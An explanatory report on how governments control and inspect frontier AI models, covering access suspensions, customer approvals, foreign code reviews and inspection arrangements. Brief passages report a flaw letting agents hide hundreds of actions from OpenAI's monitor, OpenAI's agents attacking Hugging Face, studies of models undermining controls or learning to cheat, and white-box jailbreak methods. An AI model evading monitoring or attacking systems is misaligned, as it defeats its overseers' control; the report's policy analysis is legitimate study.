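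Organisations had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that blunt restrictions could slow repairs and push staff towards less visible workarounds. She added that a ban on foreign nationals would divide security teams, many of which rely on non-American staff. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, thought officials probably should not restrict Mythos yet but might need to restrict more capable models later.

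The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after customers had been without the two models for about two and a half weeks. That is a long interruption for a security team halfway through a search for flaws, though not for most businesses.

### Government approval of customers

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI restricted access before release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials wanted to be sure that OpenAI had adequate safeguards, because GPT-5.6 had abilities similar to Mythos's. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told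 staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI agreed and previewed the model to the partners. According to Topky.sk's *OpenAI obmedzuje nové AI modely*, it also said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term standard, because it kept the best tools from users and security specialists. Legally, the demand on OpenAI was a request, unlike the order to Anthropic.

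In July the arrangement reportedly spread to Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, cyber-defence programmes that give selected organisations early access to models that are good at hacking. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites a CNBC report that the programmes' partner lists would need government approval. One of CNBC's sources said officials would handle the approvals through Gold Eagle, a new government clearing house for software flaws. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary.

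Officials may have good reasons to check a developer's customer list. For example, they may know that a foreign intelligence service controls a company that looks harmless to the developer. But a hospital or a small software firm that officials have never heard of may wait longer than a defence contractor, even if it needs the tool more. Officials also have to learn who customers are to approve them one at a time, so a control on the service can reveal a little customer data.

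These measures controlled who could use a model. As publicly described, none of them gave officials the developers' code, weights or customers' prompts. Even if a developer had refused every request to inspect its systems, its customers would still have been exposed to the measures.

### Contractors and Claude

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic affects customers through their own contracts. Since the September ruling, contractors have had to keep Claude out of their work for the department, but the California judgment leaves them free to use it elsewhere. EFF wrote earlier in the dispute that the designation in effect banned contractors from dealing with the company, which describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original announcement better than the restrictions the courts left in place.

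In practice, companies may find it hard to separate military uses of Claude from other uses. An aircraft maker might use Claude to write software for both a fighter jet and an airliner. It would have to find every use of Claude in the military project, including other suppliers' tools that send requests to Claude in the background, and get its subcontractors to do the same. It would then need to test a replacement. Some firms may decide it is cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to maintain two sets of tools, which would give the exclusion some of the effect that the California court refused to allow.

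CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for other technology suppliers. CCIA is a technology industry association, so it has an interest in a narrow reading of the law. But its concern is reasonable for customers too, because a contractor choosing an AI supplier now has to consider whether that supplier might get into a dispute with the Pentagon over usage terms, and the contractor can neither predict nor control such a dispute.

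### Did customers change supplier?

The Pentagon and its contractors have to replace Claude in work covered by the exclusion, so their switching is weak evidence of which supplier they would prefer. There is little evidence about customers who could choose freely, and it is mixed.

Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic resisted the Pentagon over surveillance and other issues. This suggests that the refusal attracted some people, but the app is free to download and many may have kept using ChatGPT as well. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The dispute did not stop the company from growing, though new products could explain the whole increase.

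The public evidence of how the June suspension affected customers is mostly a warning from Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, in which Anthropic warned investors that it might lose revenue because of the government's actions and that similar restrictions could return. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the Reuters report doesn't say how many customers left. Revenue figures also wouldn't show whether a customer had kept its contract with Anthropic but lined up a second supplier as a precaution.

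## What happens when several governments want the same access?

A developer that sells its models worldwide can expect requests from more than one government. The precedent argument is that a developer that opens its code or models to one state will find it harder to refuse another. In their 2015 paper on encryption, Abelson and colleagues asked whether a British company would have to give Chinese police access to its messaging app if people in China used it.

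The argument matters for security because each agency that holds a copy of the weights adds to the risk. The invented figures used earlier were a yearly risk of 2 per cent for the developer and 5 per cent for each agency. With those figures, the chance of at least one loss in a year rises from 6.9 per cent with one agency to about 24 per cent with five. If the five agencies only inspect the weights, at a risk of 0.5 per cent each, the chance is about 4.4 per cent.

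### Does one agreement lead to another?

A developer that has given one government access can no longer tell the next that access is impossible, and any tool it had to build for the purpose already exists. Officials can also threaten to close their market to the developer, and they have more reason to try this if they know that a rival state succeeded.

In August 2010, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India threatened to block BlackBerry services unless their agencies could monitor messages. BlackBerry's maker, Research In Motion, replied that it applied one standard for lawful access everywhere and made no special deals. It evidently expected governments to compare terms. In 2003, Microsoft began letting governments read the Windows source code. Russia and China joined within weeks, and dozens of countries followed. But Microsoft designed the programme for many governments, so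 its growth doesn't show that the company couldn't refuse governments that asked.

Apple's general counsel told Congress in April 2016 that Chinese authorities had asked for the company's source code within the previous two years and that Apple had refused. Apple kept selling phones in China. However, it had not given its source code to the FBI either, so China could not point to a precedent.

### Russia's code reviews and ArcSight

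The best evidence comes from security software that Western companies sold in Russia. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) made ArcSight, which collects activity records from across a network and alerts analysts to suspicious patterns, such as many failed logins within a few seconds. The US Army, Navy and Air Force relied on it, and the Pentagon used it to protect a network for classified information. HPE also wanted to sell ArcSight to Russian government bodies, but first needed a certificate from a Russian defence agency.

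In 2016 Echelon, a testing company with close ties to the Russian military, examined ArcSight's source code for the agency, according to Fortune's *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017), a Reuters report. HPE said that it closely supervised the work at its own research centre outside Russia and that no code left the building. Schneier wrote in *HP Shared ArcSight Source Code with Russians* that HPE gave the Russians a copy. If HPE's account is right, they inspected the code but did not receive a copy.

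An inspector can still remember a flaw after reviewing the code. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that they found vulnerabilities in half the products they reviewed. The company's president said he had to report flaws to the Russian government, but did so only after telling the developer and getting its permission. Six former US intelligence officials were among those who warned that the review could help Moscow blind the American military to an attack. But Alan Paller, who founded a training institute for security analysts, said hackers would first have to get past firewalls and other defences.

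Nobody Reuters interviewed knew of a hack that the review had made possible, and there appears to be no later public report tracing an attack to one of these reviews. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can often tell which flaw an intruder used but rarely learn how the intruder found it.

Russia said it wanted to check that American spies had not hidden anything in HPE's ArcSight software. Rosenzweig (2017), in *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me*, considered the request reasonable on its face, and Britain had Huawei's code examined for a similar reason. But he was troubled that the US military depended on the same product. The Pentagon had not reviewed ArcSight's source code itself. HPE had not told the Pentagon agency that runs its networks about the Russian review, and no contract required HPE to do so.

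Other companies handled the Russian demands differently, according to that report and Fortune's *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017).

| Company | Policy on government code reviews |
|---|---|
| Cisco, SAP | Agreed to Russian reviews |
| HPE | Allowed Russian reviews for years, on its own premises |
| McAfee | Allowed Echelon to review code in the US, then ended reviews for foreign governments in 2017 |
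| Symantec | From early 2016, refused every review that a government required for entry to its market |
| Micro Focus, which bought ArcSight in 2017 | Restricted reviews by "high-risk" governments and required its chief executive's approval |

McAfee's experience counts against the strongest version of the precedent argument, because the company withdrew access it had already given. It said it had no evidence that the reviews had caused a security problem. Micro Focus planned to treat governments differently, but the reports do not describe how well that worked. Symantec's blanket refusal fits the precedent argument better, since a company that refuses everyone never has to explain why it trusts one state over another. None of these companies is known to have tried to refuse a second government and failed because it had given access to the first.

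### The US disclosure law

In October 2017 Senator Jeanne Shaheen wrote to the defence secretary about ArcSight (Shaheen, 2017). The following year Congress passed section 1655 of the annual defence act, which bars the Pentagon from using certain technology unless the supplier discloses foreign reviews of its code. The law does not forbid the reviews, but if a disclosure reveals a risk to national security, the defence secretary must take whatever measures he considers appropriate.

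The Pentagon took until November 2024 to propose detailed rules (Federal Register, 2024), which it estimated would apply to about 4,100 companies a year. Suppliers would have to disclose reviews of their code since August 2013. The law covers reviews by any foreign government if the code was written specially for the Pentagon, but for other products it covers only reviews by governments on a list of countries of concern. Inside Government Contracts' *Department of Defense Publishes Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) notes that the proposed rule drops the country limit and also covers reviews by any foreign person. No final rule appears to have followed.

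If the Pentagon adopted the rule as drafted, an American AI developer that let British testers read its source code might have to report it in the same way as a review by Russia. The rule might not cover model weights, because the draft defines source code as code in a human-readable programming language, and weights are numbers. A developer could therefore argue that it need not report a foreign inspection of a commercial model's weights, even though they may be more valuable than the code.

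The law also helps suppliers resist Russian demands for code reviews, because they can say that they might lose their Pentagon contracts if they agree. That reason does not apply to demands from the United States.

### China's intelligence law and vulnerability rule

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend outside China, and Chinese officials deny that the law makes companies break other countries' laws. People can complain to higher authorities about abuses, but no judge has to approve a request. A company under Chinese control would therefore struggle to prove to a foreign developer that it could refuse a request.

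Since September 2021, a more specific rule has required companies that supply "network products" in China to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. The regulation's text places this duty on suppliers, as the Atlantic Council says, although Lostri, Cary and del Rosso (2023) describe it as falling on researchers. Researchers are encouraged to report too. Many flaws take longer than two days to fix, so the ministry can collect details of weaknesses that attackers could still use.

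*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) is the main study of the rule. One of the two researchers told PRI (2024) that the system resembled ordering American companies to report flaws to the civilian agency CISA, then inviting the CIA and NSA to work with CISA's database. According to a *Wired* article reposted by Low (2023), recipients of the reports include the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, as well as a university and a security firm that have both worked with military hackers.

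The evidence that spies can get the reports is therefore fairly strong. The evidence that they use them is more circumstantial:

- **Before the rule.** The research company Recorded Future found in 2017 that China's national vulnerability database held back serious flaws while officials assessed their value for spying. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* adds that the database later changed publication dates to hide this.
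- **After the rule.** Microsoft judged in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new reporting duty. The timing fits, but Microsoft did not publish a case in which it followed one reported flaw from the ministry to an attack.
- **Leaked messages.** Employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed asking the police ministry for flaws that researchers had demonstrated at a hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). This concerns a contest and not the 48-hour rule, though it suggests that contractors expected the state to share such material.

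The Chinese foreign ministry told Insurance Journal that the regulations were meant to prevent leaks. Early reporting can help a government protect its own networks. But the NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for years, and China's spies have a similar reason to keep a useful flaw secret.

Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* reports that at least some foreign firms comply. One of them complained that it got no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so the rule probably affects them mostly through their suppliers. If a company that sells routers in China finds a flaw in one, the ministry may learn of it before an American AI developer that uses the same router does.

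### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled customers

Anthropic already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. On 5 September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries Anthropic does not serve, wherever the organisation operates.

Anthropic's main reason for the ban was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also said they could use Claude to serve the Chinese military, or train competing models on Claude's answers. An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. The Pentagon later used a similar argument about Chinese law against Anthropic's foreign staff.

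The ban limits query access. It is not an example of a developer refusing a Chinese demand for code or weights, since no such demand to Anthropic is publicly known, but it does show that a developer can openly favour some countries. In the same month, Anthropic described how it had given American and British government testers versions of its models without safeguards. Openly favouring some countries might be much more expensive for a company with factories or a large share of its customers in China.

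The ban also depends on customers being honest about who they are. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's model against about thirty targets in late 2025. A company that is 49 per cent owned by Chinese firms also stays under the ownership limit, though those firms may still have a lot of influence over it.

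Other countries can apply Anthropic's reasoning to American companies. A European bank could point out that US law can compel Anthropic to disclose customer data, and that the US government cut foreigners off from two of the company's models in June 2026. American surveillance law involves more judicial oversight than China's, but a foreign customer may care less about that oversight than about whether a state can compel its supplier.

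### Trade agreements that protect source code

Governments can also promise each other not to make such demands. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020, forbids the three countries to require access to a company's source code, or to algorithms expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

The article makes an exception for regulators and courts, which may still require a company to provide code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they protect it against unauthorised disclosure. Supporters say this leaves regulators all the access they need. Critics reply that an agency may want to examine every powerful model before release, without suspecting any particular one, and that a company could argue such a routine check is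 not "specific". "Inspection" and "examination" are broad, so the regulator would have a reasonable case, but the question seems untested.

The protection has other gaps. The USMCA's digital chapter does not apply to government procurement. Russia could probably have demanded the ArcSight review even under such an agreement, because HPE needed the certificate to sell to the public sector. Countries can also invoke a separate exception for essential security. The article does not mention model weights, which a government could argue are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it.

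The US position has changed twice. American negotiators for years promoted trade clauses that bar governments from demanding source code, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in digital trade talks at the World Trade Organization, saying that Congress needed room to decide how to regulate large technology companies. Business groups objected that the withdrawal would make it easier for China and others to demand code. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained no source-code clause. The second Trump administration returned to the earlier approach and in October 2025 signed an agreement with Malaysia that bars demands for source code as a condition of doing business there.

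A trade clause can help a company refuse a foreign regulator, because the company can ask its own government to complain. It does not protect an American company from demands by the US government.

### The request to delay British testing

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model".

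The security reason has some merit. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, a head start gives American agencies time to repair their own systems. Having fewer testers also means fewer people who might leak or misuse the model. But British testers normally get only query access, and delaying their work could leave weaknesses like those they found in 2025 in place for longer.

The official's claim about a consistent policy is harder to assess. A British minister told the House of Lords in June that UK AISI had been one of the few organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that it had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Both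 statements fit the official's claim only if the US examined each model first. In April 2024, the two countries' institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's announcement.

Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The company said only a set of American organisations had the model and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access.

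British officials played down the dispute in public. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* quotes a government statement that the institute was still working closely with the US and both companies, and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders". The *Telegraph* reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied US officials to change their minds.

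The lobbying seems to have worked. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays the *Telegraph*'s report of 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The next day Narayan announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so his announcement did not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1.

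If the request had stood, reviews could have taken much longer. If the US used the full 30 days allowed under the June order and Britain then took another 30, the two reviews would last 60 days, longer than the median gap of 49 days between a leading developer's releases in 2026. Joint testing would avoid most of that delay.

NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan, asked how long the new arrangement would last, said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In practice, UK AISI needs the US government's tolerance as well as the developer's agreement. The EU's legal powers would not prevent a similar delay, because they apply only once a model is on the European market, and the US government could ask a developer to postpone launching there.

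## Can a government inspect a model without taking a copy?

A government can inspect a model without taking a copy for most purposes. Studying a model's weights requires running calculations on them, which an agency can do while the file stays on the developer's machines. Each government that inspects the model this way adds a small security risk, but does not create another copy that could be stolen. However, the agency has to trust the developer on some points, most importantly that the model and code it inspected are the ones customers use.

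### What deeper access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that rigorous audits require more than black-box access, the ability to query a model and see its outputs. As far as was publicly known, outside auditors of the leading closed models had little more than that at the time.

A tester who can only ask questions cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The results also depend on which questions the tester thinks of, and a developer that knows the questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, the tester can calculate how small changes to a prompt would alter the answer, and use this to work towards a jailbreak step by step instead of guessing.

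The paper compares the techniques that each kind of access allows. Under what it calls "de facto white-box" access, testers can run any analysis they like on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. They can still use every attack, retraining method and interpretability tool that the paper lists. This is the main technical reason to think that a government rarely needs its own copy of a model. However, the comparison shows what is possible in principle, and a developer's interface may allow much less.

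*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum. Such testing works on any kind of model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis and are compatible, since the minimum may not be enough. An agency that follows this one would want a specific reason before asking for deeper access.

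Later experience partly supports both. In summer 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new flaws, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored (Soni and Mehraj, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). Someone who could only question a model would probably have missed these flaws, because customers never deal with the monitoring system. But OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent mostly by attacking the product, after early access had taught its team how the parts fitted together.

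Deeper access can also produce more material than people can read. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong or left out key details. A government with full access would have the same problem unless it also had enough time and skilled staff.

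### Why reading the code does not reveal what a model has learned

In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, and a patient reader can find them in the code. The code that runs an AI model mostly describes how to multiply and add stored numbers. The model's behavior depends on those numbers, which the training process sets automatically.

A toy spam filter shows the difference between a model's code and its stored numbers. The filter counts the exclamation marks in a message and multiplies the count by one stored number. If the sender is a known contact, it adds a second stored number. It blocks the message if the total is above zero. With the same code, stored numbers of 1 and −5 make the filter block strangers who use exclamation marks, while −1 and 5 make it let those strangers through and block known contacts. A frontier model has billions of such numbers, and researchers can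 so far interpret only part of what they do.

Code can still reveal a lot about the system around the model. An inspector can find a disabled filter, a log that records too much, or a way for an agent to escape monitoring. Training code also shows which behaviour the developer rewarded, which may explain why a model learned to cheat. Mother Jones reports that METR argued in October 2026 that outside evaluators should ideally have as much access to the codebase, including training code, as an employee studying the same questions. Inspectors still have to test the model or analyse its weights for evidence of what it learned.

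### Four ways to inspect

| Arrangement | Who can copy what | Who logs access | What the government takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room | Inspectors take out approved notes and whatever they remember | The developer, though inspectors can keep their own record | That the room contains all the relevant code, and that customers use that code |
| Remote analysis | Analysts receive results up to an agreed size; weights stay inside | The secure environment, which can give both sides the log | That the loaded model is the one in use, and that the hardware is sound |
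| Auditor who reports findings | The auditor may keep confidential papers; the government gets conclusions | The developer and the auditor | The auditor's skill, independence and security, and the developer's honesty |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators work on company devices; outsiders get a redacted report | The developer | That evaluators saw enough, and that redactions conceal only legitimate secrets |

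Inspectors can work in a reading room on the developer's premises. The government and the developer first agree on which code and records the inspectors need. The developer loads this material onto computers with no outside connection. Inspectors leave their phones at the door, then read and search the code and run agreed tests. The developer checks their notes before they leave.

The OpenAI monitoring review came close to inspection without taking a copy. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. Soni and Mehraj report that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the devices OpenAI issued to them "never left the premises". Nothing in these terms would prevent a government team from working the same way.

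OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A government could ask for a second visit to check. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not reveal redacted material on their own. An agency would want the full report, but a copy would be a target for theft because it describes the developer's weak points. Officials could read it on site and take away only their conclusions.

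Because the developer keeps the log, it also learns which files interested the inspectors. That matters little in a routine check but could warn a dishonest employee during an investigation.

A government can analyze a model remotely inside a secure computing environment, a sealed area on the developer's or a third party's computers. A government analyst writes a test program and sends it there in encrypted form. The developer loads the model's weights into the same area. The program runs, and a filter that both sides have approved checks the results before releasing them. The environment then erases the program and its working data.

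If the seal holds, the developer does not see the tests and the analyst cannot copy the weights. This would remove the best reason for custody, which is to keep the agency's secret test material from the developer. But a developer that cannot read the analyst's program also cannot tell a legitimate test from an attempt to extract the weights, so it has to rely on limiting the output. A cap on outgoing data, like the one proposed for SL5, protects the weights because the file is huge, but a smaller secret, such as the model's design, could still fit under the cap. The output filter therefore has to check the type of result as well as its size.

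Casper and colleagues proposed programming interfaces, secure research rooms and legal duties as ways to carry out such audits with little risk of leaks. Sealed hardware is harder to use with a frontier model than with a small one, because a frontier model runs across many chips, and the protected area has to include all of them and the connections between them.

**An independent auditor could examine the developer's evidence and give officials only its conclusions.** The government or a law would set the questions, and the auditor would promise confidentiality. The external auditors in the White House accord could work like this. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, suggested in an October interview that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance. To verify it, officials would need to see at least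 some of the auditor's evidence.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. For a 2025 review, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. In a later review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate research. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An auditor can therefore publish an unwelcome judgement while depending on the developer for evidence. But the auditor will find it harder to notice that a document is missing than to find a weak argument in one it has received.

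Auditors may also have a financial interest in pleasing the developer. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first named evaluator and pays for the work directly. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and cites an open letter from evaluators opposing such ties. A government could reduce the conflict by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on all developers.

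The auditor's computers become a target too. In its *Updates*, METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that works for several developers should therefore leave each developer's papers on that developer's premises where it can.

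### Evaluators inside the company

**Embedded evaluators** work inside a developer for weeks or months. They can follow a model through training, ask follow-up questions and notice things that nobody would put in a report to outsiders. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

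Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR that access. It said that publishing all the evidence about its models' safety would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would instead let outsiders study the evidence and report their conclusions. A month later, OpenAI announced its programme with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

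| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff, from October | Six staff for four months | Approved staff for six weeks, from early December |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Relevant code, data and training results; answers from unfinished models | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
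| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| Publication | Anthropic can redact narrowly but cannot veto findings | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

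NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes the terms of METR's access at Anthropic. Anthropic also plans two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, started on the lowest tier, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their training or the controls on them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable.

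Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and objected to the limits on whom they could interview. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards yet existed for this work, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the programme might satisfy the White House accord but fell short of Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, questioned the assessors' independence.

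The critics are right that the programme falls short of the pledge, but an employee's access is not always the best measure. A government looking for a planted behaviour needs to analyse the weights more than it needs to read the company's Slack messages. METR cannot see Anthropic's model architecture, which probably limits how far it can study a model's internal workings. Apollo can question unfinished models, but the published terms do not mention white-box access to them. Goodfire may examine the models most closely, since it will use tools that interpret their internal computation during training. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

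Embedded evaluators are also new insiders, and one who moves between teams may learn more of a company's methods than most of its engineers do. Soni and Mehraj report that AI companies worry evaluators could take secrets to rivals. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The first large result from METR's access shows how little of the evidence may reach a government. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, unlike after the summer review at OpenAI. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence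 had several plausible interpretations, so the hidden material might not settle the matter.

Officials who see only the published version have to trust METR's judgement. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its terms do not mention giving them to a government. To check the evidence, an agency could send a few cleared officials to read the full version at the company. In Europe, the Commission could probably request the full version under Article 91 of the AI Act if it needed the evidence to check compliance.

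### Is the inspected code the code in use?

Britain spent years dealing with this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined the source code of products used in British networks. Huawei owned the centre and employed the staff. From 2014 a board chaired by a senior British intelligence official published yearly reports on the centre's work.

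A compiler turns source code, the text that programmers write, into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. Inspectors at the centre in Banbury could read Huawei's source code, but phone masts ran binaries that Huawei had compiled. If Huawei had added a hidden function just before compiling, the inspectors could have read every line they received without finding it.

The obvious way to check that the inspected code matches the installed software is to compile it and compare the result with the installed binary. Huawei's processes made this very difficult. In 2019 the board reported that it still could not be confident that the software in British networks was built from the inspected code. Work on the comparison had also exposed wider flaws in how Huawei built its products. One product contained 70 complete copies of four versions of the same encryption library,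 some of them old and vulnerable.

British officials blamed the defects on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. The inspections were useful because they found weaknesses that attackers could have exploited, but inspectors could not confirm that the code in Banbury matched the software in the network. In 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions had disrupted the company's supply of chips.

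Microsoft's programme for governments lets officials read Windows source code through a controlled viewer or at Microsoft's own centres, while Microsoft compiles the product and keeps control of the code. When part of the Windows code leaked in 2004, the company said the leak was unrelated to the programme. Microsoft can also tolerate such leaks better than an AI developer could tolerate the loss of its weights. After hackers viewed some of its source code in 2020, Microsoft said it designed its security on the assumption that attackers knew the code.

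TikTok's arrangement with Oracle, an American cloud company, dealt with the Huawei problem more directly. American officials feared that TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. Under a plan TikTok began to carry out in 2022, Oracle would review the source code, compile the app itself and send it to the app stores, so users would get software built from the code Oracle had received.

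| Review | Who reads the code | Who compiles it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Cleared staff employed by Huawei | Huawei | Inspectors could not match code to installed software |
| Microsoft programme | Government officials | Microsoft | Readers depend on Microsoft to compile the same code |
| TikTok and Oracle | Oracle | Oracle | The code was vast and kept changing |

The Justice Department told a court in 2024 that TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines, and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. TikTok would keep changing the code in the meantime. The government did not trust the arrangement, and in January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law banning the app unless ByteDance sold it. A joint venture with American investors took over much of the US business in January 2026. Oracle remained its security partner, and the venture planned to retrain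 the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Retraining addresses what the algorithm had already learned, which Oracle could not have found by reading code.

### Three ways to prove that two things match

**Reproducible builds** would have solved much of the Huawei problem. Two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different binaries, because the compiler records the time, the name of a folder or the order in which it found the files. Developers can remove these differences and specify exactly which compiler and settings to use, so that everyone who compiles the code that way gets an identical file. An inspector can then compile the code in the reading room and compare the result with the program on the developer's servers.

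A match shows that the program came from the inspected code, but that code may still be unsafe. The computer scientist Ken Thompson pointed out in 1984 that a corrupted compiler could insert the same hidden function in both copies. Careful inspectors check for this with a second, unrelated compiler.

The method works for the software that runs or monitors a model, but rarely for the weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Thousands of chips working in parallel may add in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow during training, so repeating a run can produce different weights. Even if a developer eliminated these differences, an inspector would have to repeat a training run that may have cost hundreds of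 millions of dollars.

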